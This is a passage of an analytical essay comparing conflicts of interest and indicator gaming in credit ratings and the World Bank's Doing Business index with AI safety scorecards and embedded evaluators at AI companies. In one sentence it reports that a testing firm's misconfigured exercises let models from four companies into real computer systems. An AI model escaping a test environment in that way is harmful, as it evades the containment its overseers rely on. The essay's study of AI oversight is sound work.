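Policies can also change faster than new editions appear. The reviewers' grading sheets list version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, from April 29. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.3 followed on May 26 and version 3.4 on July 8, the day after the index came out.

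The institute asks its reviewers to grade against absolute standards. Grading companies against their peers would have hidden the decline even more. If four companies score 60, 50, 40 and 30 and each then loses ten points, their ranks and their distances from the average stay the same, so a reader who saw only the ranking would think nothing had changed.

A worse flaw of grading against the best existing practice is that a company's grade can rise because the leader weakened its practice. If the leader scores 75% on some criterion and a competitor scores 50%, the competitor's grade is about 67%. If the leader then weakens its policy and drops to 50%, the competitor's grade rises to 100% although it has changed nothing.

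Absolute standards protect against this only if they stay fixed. Reviewers' idea of a B- comes partly from the frameworks they have read. If those frameworks all get weaker, a reviewer could become more lenient without noticing, much as the credit agencies did during Asia's boom.

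## Who pays the rater

Some raters have a reason to be lenient or harsh, unlike a reviewer whose standards slip by honest mistake along with the industry's. The rated body may pay for its own rating, buy something else from the rater, or control information the rater needs. The rater may also favour or oppose it for political or national reasons. Economists have studied payment most closely, because credit rating agencies changed who pays them about fifty years ago.

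### When the borrower pays

Rating agencies used to sell their ratings to investors. Bush explains in *Dealing with the conflicts of interest of credit rating agencies* that they stopped because investors who had not paid could photocopy a published rating or hear about it from those who had. Around 1970, the large agencies began charging the borrowers instead, an arrangement called issuer-pays. By 2011, it accounted for 99% of the outstanding ratings from agencies that American regulators recognised. The danger is that a borrower who dislikes a grade can take its business to another agency.

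Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, found a way to isolate the effect of payment. Moody's was already charging companies for rating their bonds when Standard and Poor's still charged investors. Standard and Poor's switched in 1974. The researchers compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after that date:

effect of the switch = (S&P rating − Moody's rating) after 1974 − (S&P rating − Moody's rating) before 1974

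Before the switch, Standard and Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's on average. Afterwards its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. A general improvement in bond quality can't explain this, because it would have raised Moody's ratings too.

Borrowers who pay the agencies also give them private information, which the agencies could cite in their defence. Bush notes that before 1970, when agencies worked from public information, their ratings predicted no better than other measures. But private information should lower some ratings and raise others. Jiang and colleagues found that Standard and Poor's raised its ratings only where the conflict of interest was greater, on bonds that promised higher fees or came from weaker borrowers. Favouritism explains that pattern better than private information does, although the study can't show that the earlier, stricter ratings were more accurate.

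*Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013) compares the accuracy of ratings from Moody's and Rapid Ratings, a firm funded by investor subscriptions. Moody's ratings were more stable but slower to reflect a rising risk of default. Part of that difference may come from the firms' methods rather than from who pays them. Rapid Ratings calculates its grades from company accounts, whereas Moody's uses committees and tries to avoid changes it might soon have to reverse.

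An agency's other defence is its reputation, since investors will ignore a rater that flatters its clients. This works only if the agency is likely enough to be caught. Suppose a flattering grade brings in $1 million and a scandal over inflated grades would cost $50 million in future business. Flattering a client then pays if the chance of a scandal is below 2%. In a boom, few borrowers default, so the chance of being caught is low. Bush reports that the quality of ratings on American mortgage securities got steadily worse between early 2005 and mid-2007, at the peak of that market. In 2003, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had concluded that borrowers' influence was not causing significant conflicts of interest, but five years later it found that some agencies had let people involved in rating decisions join discussions about fees, against the agencies' own rules.

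This evidence is about ratings of companies and mortgages. Governments also pay the big agencies, although the agencies rate some governments without being asked. A single government's fee is probably too small for losing it to matter much. PRS Group sells its political risk ratings to the people who use them, so it doesn't have this conflict.

### How China kept its place in *Doing Business*

World Bank staff changed the figures for four countries in the Bank's *Doing Business*, even though no country paid for its rank. The Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. For *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*, WilmerHale lawyers Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021) collected about five million documents, reviewed 80,000 of them and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees.

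In 2017, the Bank was asking its member governments for more capital, and it expected China to play a key role. Chinese officials had complained for months that China's rank of 78th did not reflect its reforms. In October, the finished draft of the next edition placed China 85th. Its score had improved, but countries ranked near it had improved more.

Over the next few days, the Bank's senior staff looked for a way to raise that rank:

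| Proposed change | Likely effect | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Combine China's data with Hong Kong's | China rises to 70th | Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive, rejected it for political reasons |
| Use the better of Beijing and Shanghai instead of a weighted average | China's score rises, but so do those of similar countries | Staff judged it unworkable |
| Change three of China's own figures | China rises to 78th | The Bank published it |

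After the second idea failed, the senior director responsible suggested publishing the real figures with an explanation of China's progress. According to the investigators, Georgieva instead asked Simeon Djankov, an adviser who had helped found *Doing Business*, to see the report through to publication. With his involvement, a few managers searched for figures that were open to "reasonable question" and could be changed without disturbing other countries' scores.

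The managers gave China more credit for a law on secured loans than they had at first. The law was a convenient choice because experts disagreed about its effect and no other country had one like it. The managers also changed figures for starting a business and paying taxes. Together, the three changes raised China's score by almost one point out of 100, which moved it up seven places. Djankov replied, "Excellent work. Please go ahead with report publication."

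The investigators found that Georgieva later thanked the senior director for doing his "bit for multilateralism". They also found that aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, had pressed for changes, but they found no proof that Kim had ordered improper ones. They did not accuse Chinese officials of doing anything wrong.

Georgieva denied asking Djankov to get involved, and Djankov denied having any role. The investigators believed the staff, partly because emails and building records supported their account. By the time the investigation came out, Georgieva was head of the IMF. She said in a statement that she disagreed "fundamentally with the findings and interpretations" (Gold, 2021, *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities*). The IMF's board reviewed the matter in October 2021, decided that the evidence did not conclusively show that she had acted improperly,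 and reaffirmed its confidence in her.

### Advice for sale

Saudi Arabia, by contrast, was buying advice from the Bank, some of it on the subjects that *Doing Business* measured. In a speech in Saudi Arabia in January 2019, Djankov predicted that this advice would bring the country large gains in the report.

That August, the draft list of countries that had improved most put Jordan first and Saudi Arabia second. Djankov, by now a director at the Bank, told the team to find a way to move Jordan off the top. A staff member went to Jordan to check its reforms and confirmed that the data were right. The team then moved Saudi Arabia into first place instead, by adding a point for its treatment of debts and cutting the estimated time that companies spent on a new sales tax. The United Arab Emirates had a similar tax, so the team had to change its figures too, but its rank stayed the same.

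Djankov told the investigators that the idea came from two senior officials in the Bank's Middle East department, who denied it. Machen and colleagues concluded that the change was probably meant to reward Saudi Arabia for its importance to the Bank, including its advisory contracts. The change also made the Bank's advice look effective. Most of the employees they interviewed raised this conflict of interest, and some said advisory colleagues lobbied for the countries they advised. After the 2018 edition, the Bank also worked with Chinese officials on advisory projects to improve China's *Doing Business* results.

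Djankov's decision on Azerbaijan was driven by distrust of its government, not by money. He suspected the government of influencing the local experts who supplied the data. The team checked and confirmed most of the reforms, but Djankov ordered it to leave out three of them, and Azerbaijan lost almost two points and its place among the top improvers. He defended the decision as correct. Even if his suspicion was justified, he had put it ahead of the evidence that the team had collected.

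The employees who made these changes knew they were improper. Many feared for their careers, and some on short contracts feared losing the right to live in the United States. The lack of written rules also made it harder to resist. When Djankov brought forward a change of method that hurt Azerbaijan, staff believed this broke Bank policy, but none could point to the rule.

The Bank suspended *Doing Business* in August 2020 and closed it in September 2021, after governments had spent years adjusting their laws to climb the ranking. The Bank's chief economist, Paul Romer, had publicly criticised the rankings in 2018 and resigned soon afterwards. Romer's *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal* suggests that some staff may have quietly resisted by proposing to use the better of the two cities, knowing that this would raise China's competitors as well.

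The World Bank is a public institution that doesn't sell ratings or try to enrich shareholders, but it still needed something from China and Saudi Arabia. A non-profit that rates AI developers could be in a similar position if it needed their money, data or goodwill.

### Raters' home countries

*The Home Bias in Sovereign Ratings* (Fuchs and Gehring, 2017) examined the ratings nine agencies from six countries gave to governments around the world. Economic and political conditions explained most of the differences in ratings. But agencies gave higher ratings than those conditions justified when rating their own country, countries with a similar culture, and countries where banks from the agency's home country had a lot of money at stake.

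A shared or similar language accounted for most of the advantage that agencies gave their home countries, which suggests that familiarity matters more than patriotism. An analyst who can read a country's newspapers may feel surer about its prospects, and that confidence may even be justified. The effect of bank lending is harder to justify, because a bank's exposure to a country doesn't make that country more likely to repay.

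American companies took the top four places in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* of July 2026, and the institute is American too. Five of the nine companies graded were American, so the chance of that result would be 5 in 126, or 4%, if nationality had no connection with the grades. But American developers have also published more about safety than most of their competitors, much of it in English, so a fair rater could reach the same result. The institute points out that the three failing companies come from different regions: xAI from the United States, DeepSeek from China and Mistral from Europe.

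Grades from governments deserve more suspicion on this point. In 2025, CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, published an evaluation that rated DeepSeek's models below American ones. Its findings may well be correct, but CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American exports.

### Who stands behind the AI scorecards

None of the five AI scorecards sells ratings to the companies it grades, so the evidence on issuer-pays ratings doesn't apply to them directly. But their makers have donors and causes, and one helped a company that it later graded.

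The Future of Life Institute is rich enough not to need the companies' money. According to Politico's *The little-known AI group that got $660 million* (2024), most of its wealth came from a single gift of cryptocurrency in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum. The institute has older links to several of the companies it grades. Elon Musk, who later founded xAI, gave the institute $10 million in 2015. Jaan Tallinn, one of its co-founders, led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Another co-founder, Victoria Krakovna, has worked as a researcher at Google DeepMind.

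The grades don't follow these links in any consistent way. Musk's company received a failing grade in July 2026, while Anthropic came first. AI Lab Watch, which had no funding, and Stanford's Transparency Index also ranked Anthropic above OpenAI, so that order doesn't depend on the institute. Still, if a credit agency's co-founder had invested in the borrower with the best grade, readers would want to know how the agency had kept that person away from the decision. Outside reviewers grade the AI companies, but the institute picks the reviewers and the indicators.

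The institute also campaigns for limits on AI development. In March 2023, it published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In October 2025, it organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Low grades help these campaigns because they suggest that companies can't be trusted to regulate themselves.

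A rater that is equally harsh on everyone can still rank companies correctly, so this bias matters less to a buyer choosing between two developers than to a politician who wants to know how dangerous the whole industry is. The institute's cause can affect the order if it influences what earns credit. In 2026, the institute advised Anthropic to restore its promise to pause, which is close to what the institute's own open letter had asked for. Someone who thinks unilateral pauses are useless would give a company less credit for promising one. Even a rater with no cause would have to take a side in that disagreement, because it is about what safety requires.

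Some reviewers are also campaigners. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the July 2025 panel, had signed the letter calling for a pause. Sneha Revanur, another member, founded Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored a California bill on AI safety. In December 2024, Encode asked a court to side with Musk, who was trying to block OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company. The panel nevertheless placed OpenAI second of seven. Because the institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, nobody outside can check whether Revanur graded OpenAI more harshly than the other reviewers did.

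SaferAI has its own cause, which is to get AI developers to manage risk as older dangerous industries do, and it helps write technical standards for them. More awkwardly, it helped G42 write its safety framework and then scored that framework. G42 came third of twelve, ahead of Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Good advice would produce that result, but so would a scoring method that rewards whatever SaferAI tends to advise. Among AI scorecards, this is the closest parallel to the World Bank's advisory contracts, although SaferAI was open about it and published its reasons for each score.

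### Depending on the companies for information

Of the four ties, dependence on access probably affects AI raters most. The Future of Life Institute can't require a company to answer its survey, and the answers it receives can be true but misleading. In the institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI reported that the American and British AI safety institutes and several independent organisations, including Pattern Labs, had tested its o3 model before release. Pattern Labs soon changed its name to Irregular, and in 2026 its misconfigured exercises let models from four companies into real computer systems. A reviewer in 2025 could reasonably have counted Pattern Labs' involvement in OpenAI's favour.

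A rater also has to decide how to grade a company that discloses nothing. The head of Redwood Research, who writes on the forum LessWrong as Buck, notes that if the rater makes its best guess, a company with something to hide gains by staying quiet, but if the rater marks the company down, the grade no longer reflects how safe the company is likely to be. AI Lab Watch at first gave Google a poor score for security because Google had disclosed little about it. Some people at Google DeepMind knew more and found the scorecard less credible as a result.

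In theory, nearly every company should disclose its score voluntarily. Suppose companies' true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and a rater gives silent companies the average, 50. Every company above 50 will disclose its score, and every company below 50 will stay silent. The silent companies now average 25, so a sensible rater lowers its guess to 25, and the companies between 25 and 50 disclose as well. This continues until only the very worst are silent. The argument fails if good companies have other reasons to stay silent, and security may be one.

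Needing access to companies can also make a rater less critical of them. Buck notes that comparing companies discourages them from sharing information, and lists METR's *Frontier Risk Report* among assessments that deliberately make comparison very hard. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Scorecard makers can compare companies but see little of what happens inside them, whereas METR saw much more in an exercise that wasn't designed to tell customers which company to prefer.

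### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

After the breaches of summer 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outsiders work inside their companies. These embedded assessors could supply the private information that scorecards lack, though they don't issue grades. In mid-October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR and set conditions for independence, such as holding no shares in Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised similar access in September. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

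The details differ a good deal. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can insist on removing certain sensitive findings. Information about the terms at OpenAI comes mainly from the assessors' own announcements, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

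| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Internal tools, company equipment and office space | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected safety tests and past transcripts |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for certain sensitive findings | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for any non-public information |
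| Other limits on publishing | No company veto | Statements by employees need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | No results on models that only OpenAI's staff can use |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. A delay may be reasonable if a report describes a weakness that attackers could use, but it could also keep bad news from coming out until after a new model is released. Transluce may not publish results about internal models, which leaves a larger gap because OpenAI's most capable models may be the ones it hasn't released. The full findings go only to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

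Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI provides computing power, equipment and desks and must approve the staff. Transluce says its access is not "employee-level". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more staff.

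*OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in early December, Alex Meinke of Apollo Research complained that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Whoever is right, Apollo Research could complain in public without waiting for the final report, partly because it had negotiated the right to explain the limits of its work.

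Goodfire is in a weaker position to judge OpenAI. OpenAI says its own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls this close to contract work and cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, is in a similar position because it is also a business partner that helps companies adopt Claude.

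METR's reports on Anthropic are the best evidence so far of what an embedded assessor can publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, but they had seen only the company's internal report.

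In November, METR published two reports based on much deeper access. The *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low. But it contradicted the company on an important point, finding it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

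According to the other report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help competitors move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose which important evidence was missing, but readers can't judge whether those conclusions follow from the evidence.

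That depends heavily on METR's independence. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it has too little. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. An accountant with close personal ties to a client would have to step aside. Gyges also objects that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority it has. The last point is the hardest to answer. Anthropic could respond to a bad report by ending the access that makes METR's reports valuable, whereas a bank can't expel its government supervisors. The disagreement over the warning threshold is a good sign, but it concerned models whose risk both sides thought was low. Nobody yet knows what would happen if METR concluded that a profitable model was too dangerous to use.

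### Proposals for paying auditors

Donations now pay for much of this work, and they may not cover regular audits of every large developer. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. The plan is modeled on the German inspection association TÜV. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers.

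Each company would pay perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a fund run by an independent non-profit. For companies that spend $19 billion to $100 billion, that is roughly $10 million to $50 million each, about what a large American company pays its financial auditors. Assessors would move to a different company after a set period.

The money would still come from the companies, but no company could punish an assessor by taking its business elsewhere. An assessor with only one client may lose all its income if it upsets that client. If ten companies contribute equally to a fund and one leaves in anger, the fund loses a tenth of its income. The plan is weaker if all ten decide that the audits have become too strict, because they could stop paying together unless a law obliged them to continue. Koivula and Tlaie would also have the Frontier Model Forum, an industry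 body, provide the first money, which would give the companies influence while the fund's rules are being written.

The proposal also has a potential conflict of interest. When it appeared, Koivula was a fellow at the Future of Life Institute and Tlaie at SaferAI, and organisations like theirs might qualify for the money. That doesn't make it a bad plan, but someone else should decide who counts as a qualified assessor.

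Insurers could also apply pressure. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that they charge less to companies that pass a credible assessment, which would give developers a reason to pay for one. An insurer loses money if an auditor is too lenient, so it has a better reason than the developer to choose a strict one. But it will care only about harm that it might have to pay for. Koivula and Tlaie therefore want laws that make developers clearly liable for the damage their systems cause. Even then, a catastrophe could cost more than any insurer could pay.

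After the financial crisis, Congress asked the SEC to set up a system that would assign a rating agency to each new structured product, the kind of security whose ratings had failed badly. The borrower would still have paid for the rating but could no longer have shopped around for a favorable one. Bush reports that the SEC never put such a system into operation.

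## Changing the indicator instead of the risk

An honest and independent rater can still publish a misleading grade if the rated body games the indicator, which means improving what the rater measures without reducing the underlying risk. For example, a government that wants a better score for its courts can pass a law that gives judges a deadline, or it can spend ten years training more judges. If the rater only reads the law, setting a deadline is much easier. Indicator gaming doesn't require anyone to lie. World Bank staff made data wrong when they altered figures for China and Saudi Arabia, but a government that games an indicator gives the rater correct data about something that matters less than it seems to.

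### Why higher stakes can make things worse

Suppose that an AI developer's safety team has twelve months of staff time. The team can spend it on reducing risk, for example by fixing holes in the company's security, or on improving what a scorecard measures, for example by rewriting policies. For simplicity, suppose also that rewriting policies doesn't reduce risk. A month of work on risk adds one point to the company's score, and a month on policies adds three, because outsiders can read a policy more easily than they can inspect a network.

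The company also has its own reasons to reduce risk, such as avoiding lawsuits, but these get weaker once it has fixed the worst problems. After *r* months of work on risk, a further month is worth 12 − *r* to the company, in units of $10,000. Each point on the scorecard is worth *s* in the same units, so *s* measures the stakes. The company will move staff time around until a further month is worth the same in either use:

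(12 − r) + s = 3s, so r = 12 − 2s

| Value of one point | Months on reducing risk | Months on improving indicators | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| $10,000 | 10 | 2 | 16 |
| $30,000 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| $50,000 | 2 | 10 | 32 |

As the stakes rise, the company's score improves while its real safety work shrinks. A customer who watched only the score would think the company had become much safer.

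This happens because policy work earns more points per month than work on risk, and because the team can't grow. If both kinds of work earned one point a month, higher stakes would change nothing. If the company could hire extra people for $60,000 a month, it would add work on risk until (12 − r) + s = 6, or r = 6 + s. Raising the value of a point from zero to $30,000 would then increase that work from six months to nine. The company would also rewrite a lot of policies, but this would no longer take time away from work on risk.

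To prove gaming, a researcher has to show that the rated body was trying to improve its score, that the indicator improved, and that the underlying risk did not fall. Critics often show one or two of these and assume the rest.

### How governments pursued a rank

The World Bank ranked countries in *Doing Business* because it wanted them to compete. *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) quotes a 2005 Bank staff paper that compared the ranking with sport, where "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win." Within a year of the first ranking, leaders of several countries, including Algeria, Malawi and Mali, had reportedly asked for advice on improving their position rather than on regulation in general.

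Others announced targets. King Abdullah wanted Saudi Arabia among the top ten by 2010. In May 2012, Vladimir Putin ordered his government to move Russia from 120th place to 50th by 2015 and 20th by 2018. Doshi and colleagues found 51 English-language news stories from 2016 that cited senior officials from 26 countries discussing the index. Officials from half of those countries had publicly committed to a specific rank.

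Governments also set up units to meet these targets. By 2015, more than 50 countries had reform committees that used the index's data. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators* reports that in Rwanda a special unit drew up a plan each year, and a parliamentary committee could speed up the laws the plan required. The Bank itself told governments in memorandums which changes would raise their scores.

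Consultants sold similar help. Broome, a political economist at the University of Warwick, describes two American aid projects that the firm Chemonics International ran in Kosovo between 2010 and 2018. One of the projects' core objectives was to place Kosovo in the top 40, which it reached in the 2018 edition.

Countries with committees made an average of 2.7 reforms a year between 2007 and 2014, compared with 1.2 in other countries. They rose 11 places in the ranking, while the others fell 13. Each reform gained them about 1.03 places, compared with 0.55 for the others. Doshi and colleagues take this as evidence that the committees chose reforms strategically. That is plausible, but no records show when each committee started, so some governments may have set one up because they were already reforming quickly. A capable civil service might also have produced reforms that were better, not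 just reforms that scored better. Doshi and colleagues take no position on whether the reforms were good.

The effect of publishing the ranks was harder to detect. Doshi and colleagues examined the cost, time, number of procedures and minimum capital needed to start a business in 134 countries, before and after the first full ranking in 2006. After accounting for the existing downward trend, they found a break only in the number of procedures, which immediately fell by roughly 2%, and the cost, which immediately fell by roughly 5%. Neither result was statistically strong. This was a difficult test, however, because the Bank had published the data since 2002 and had already listed the best and worst countries in 2005.

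Governments may have been right to worry about a bad rank. Doshi and colleagues asked 150 American investment professionals how likely they would be to recommend investing in an unnamed emerging economy. Everyone saw the same figures for growth, inflation, unemployment and income. Some also read that the country ranked 30th in *Doing Business*, some that it ranked 130th, and the rest saw no rank. Compared with no rank, the rank of 130th lowered the average answer by about one point on a seven-point scale, while the rank of 30th made no significant difference. In the experiment, a country therefore gained more by escaping a bad rank than by earning a good one, though investors making real decisions have far more information.

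### Rules on paper and rules in practice

*Doing Business* was easy to game because it mostly measured what the rules required. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group calculates that measures of what happened in practice made up only 11.9% of the overall score's weight.

The Bank also surveyed firms about their actual experience. Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett's *How Business Is Done in the Developing World* (2015) compared the survey responses with the legally required times and found that the legal times did not summarise what firms reported "even modestly well". For construction permits, the median was 177 days by law and 30 days in the surveys (LIRNEasia's summary of the paper, *How Business is Done in the Developing World*, 2015).

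An average can hide large differences between firms. Kar, Pritchett and colleagues (2019) report in *Doing business in a deals world* that a construction permit in India should have taken about 180 days in 2014. Firms that got one said it took 33 days on average, but some had waited one day and others a year. Their explanation is that firms in many developing countries make deals instead of following rules, for example by using a political contact, paying a bribe or hiring a fixer. Where governments had little capacity to enforce their rules, stricter rules were associated with a larger share of firms getting quick results.

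If a government halves the legal time for a permit, its score improves, but a firm that always got its permits in a month won't notice. Across countries, the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group found a correlation of only 23% between official and reported times for construction permits, and 10% for electricity connections. In one country that had thoroughly simplified its permits, businesses said that approval still required a meeting with an official who expected a bribe.

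These gaps show that governments could have gamed the index, but they don't prove that any did. A minister may shorten a procedure in good faith and still fail to change how officials behave. The index made such failures hard to see because it often gave credit for a reform when a government issued the law, before anyone had implemented it.

The evaluators also studied ten countries in detail. This table shows six of them:

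| Country | Rank in the 2010 edition | Rank in the 2020 edition | What the evaluators found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 120 | 28 | Some constraints on firms got worse in business surveys |
| China | 89 | 31 | Analysts could not measure the economic effect |
| Morocco | 128 | 53 | Growth and job creation slowed |
| India | 133 | 63 | Business groups and foreign investors did not feel the benefits |
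| Rwanda | 67 | 38 | Income per person did not rise as planned |
| Jordan | 100 | 75 | Direct economic benefits were hard to identify |

Slow growth is weak evidence of gaming, since Morocco might have grown even more slowly without its reforms. Rwanda's record on credit is stronger evidence. The country made seven reforms that the index counted and rose to fourth in the world for access to credit. But in a 2019 survey, only 12% of its firms had bank finance for investment, and firms named access to finance as their main constraint more often than any other problem.

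Russia comes closest to meeting all three conditions for proof. Its president had set a target for the overall rank, and its rank for construction permits rose from 182nd of 183 countries to 26th of 190. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group reports that some survey measures of the constraints on firms worsened over the same years. But those measures can worsen for reasons unrelated to permits, and the evaluators did not accuse Russia of bad faith.

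### Chile's fall

A country's rank could also change when its government did nothing. Chile ranked 34th in the 2014 edition, and Scroll.in's *World Bank to review Chile's Ease of Doing Business ranking* lists its later ranks as 41st, 48th, 57th and, in 2018, 55th. Most of this drop happened under Michelle Bachelet, a socialist president, and Chileans had reason to ask whether the drop was deliberate.

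Paul Romer, then the World Bank's chief economist, recalculated the ranks in *Doing Business*, a blog post from January 2018, using only the indicators available for all five years. Chile fell 5 places on this basis, compared with 21 in the published ranks. Most of the published fall therefore came from changes in the method, which added topics such as the time firms spend on tax matters after filing a return.

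Sandefur and Wadhwa did a similar exercise for 2006 to 2018 in *Why the World Bank Should Ditch the "Doing Business" Rankings*. With a fixed method, Chile's rank stayed between 30th and 39th, according to Business Standard. The fixed method changed most other countries' ranks much less, but India was another exception. It had celebrated a jump from 130th to 100th in a single year, which the fixed method reduced to a modest rise.

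In an audit commissioned by the Bank, *On the Integrity of the "Ease of Doing Business" Indicators*, Morck and Shou (2018) checked the 2015, 2016 and 2017 editions for Chile and twelve other economies and found no manipulation by staff. The later investigation found altered figures in the 2018 and 2020 editions, so the two findings don't conflict. Morck and Shou thought that each major change of method had a sound economic reason, and the World Bank pointed out that an external review in 2013 had asked for broader indicators. But they also warned that frequent changes let politicians who had neglected reform blame the method, and prevented those who had reformed from proving it.

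Researchers looking for gaming face the same problem. By Broome's count, 111 of the 190 countries had a gap of more than 40 places between their best and worst published ranks. A researcher can't treat a large rise as evidence of either reform or gaming without removing the effect of the method.

### Reforms that helped

Many of the reforms were real. The share of countries where an entrepreneur could complete the legal steps to start a business in about a week rose from under 5% in 2002 to nearly a quarter by 2014. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group reviewed 103 rigorous studies of the kinds of reform the index encouraged, and about 85% found some economic benefit. Cheaper registration led more firms to start up or register, and simpler customs procedures increased trade. The review found no such evidence for construction permits or electricity connections, the two areas where the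 official times were so weakly related to what firms reported.

Some useful reforms didn't raise a country's score. The evaluators looked at 38 of the Bank's country strategies that included work related to *Doing Business*. In 74% of them, the country mostly or fully achieved the relevant aims, but only 45% also showed better indicators. A government that cared only about its rank would have had little reason to pursue reforms that didn't improve its indicators.

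The ranking also helped start work that went beyond it. Morocco's committee, founded in 2010 to focus on the index, later took up other obstacles to business and extended its methods to the regions. India created a similar index for its own states. The Bank's detailed surveys of firms gave better information about what happened in practice, but governments rarely acted on them and often acted on a humiliating rank. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group therefore concluded that the indicators were most useful for motivating reform and less useful for judging whether it had worked.

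### Measuring practice as well as law

The Bank closed *Doing Business* in September 2021 and announced a replacement in February 2022. Broome reports that Carmen Reinhart, then the Bank's chief economist, who had earlier tested credit ratings, wanted less emphasis on ranking because it had led countries to "game the system".

The replacement is now called Business Ready, or B-READY, and first appeared in October 2024 with 50 economies. The Bank scores each economy on its rules, on the public services that help firms follow them, and on how efficiently firms can operate in practice. The last part relies heavily on surveys of firms, and a government can't improve the survey results just by passing a law. The Bank publishes separate scores for the three parts and no overall rank.

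In the first edition of B-READY, economies scored better on average for their rules than for their public services. *Doing Business* could easily have missed this, because a good law raised a country's score whether or not an office existed to carry it out. It is too early to know whether governments will care enough about B-READY to try to game it. Broome expected that less emphasis on ranking would reduce its influence, and that a more open method would give consultants new targets to sell advice on.

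### Documents and conduct at AI companies

Like *Doing Business*, most AI scorecards grade what is written down rather than what happens in practice. The clearest example is Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments.

The six members of the industry's Frontier Model Forum took the first six places. OpenAI led with 83.3%, and all six scored at least 66%. The other ten companies averaged 40.7%. Seven companies received a point for sharing information about risks, largely because of Forum membership. But one point is worth only 3.3% of the total, while the two groups' averages differed by 34 percentage points. All six members had also signed the commitments in the first round, and some of them are among the richest developers, which can afford to publish more.

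A company could also earn points without doing anything. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated sound and images, their highest score, but half of the 16 made no models that produce either, and most of those passed because they had nothing to label. Four of the 30 indicators concern labelling, so such a company could start with 13%, as much as Apple earned in total.

Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a helpful step when other conduct worked against it. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. The researchers themselves questioned whether such broad commitments mean much.

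This study shows how a company could game a scorecard, but it isn't evidence that any company did. Its evidence ends in December 2024, before the researchers published their indicators. The companies could have aimed at the wording of the commitments, which they had known since 2023, but they had promised to keep those commitments anyway. The study also can't show whether the companies would have behaved differently if they hadn't signed.

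### The rise and fall of transparency scores

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index has the longest record of scores that companies might have tried to raise. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 41 in December 2025.

The first two editions used the same 100 indicators, but the researchers searched for the information themselves in 2023 and asked the developers to submit it in 2024. On average, each developer disclosed facts that had not been public before on about 17 indicators, which accounts for most of the rise. This is hard to call gaming, because the index measures disclosure and the companies disclosed more.

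The later fall looks like a collapse in openness, but the list of developers had changed. This table is a separate calculation from the published scores:

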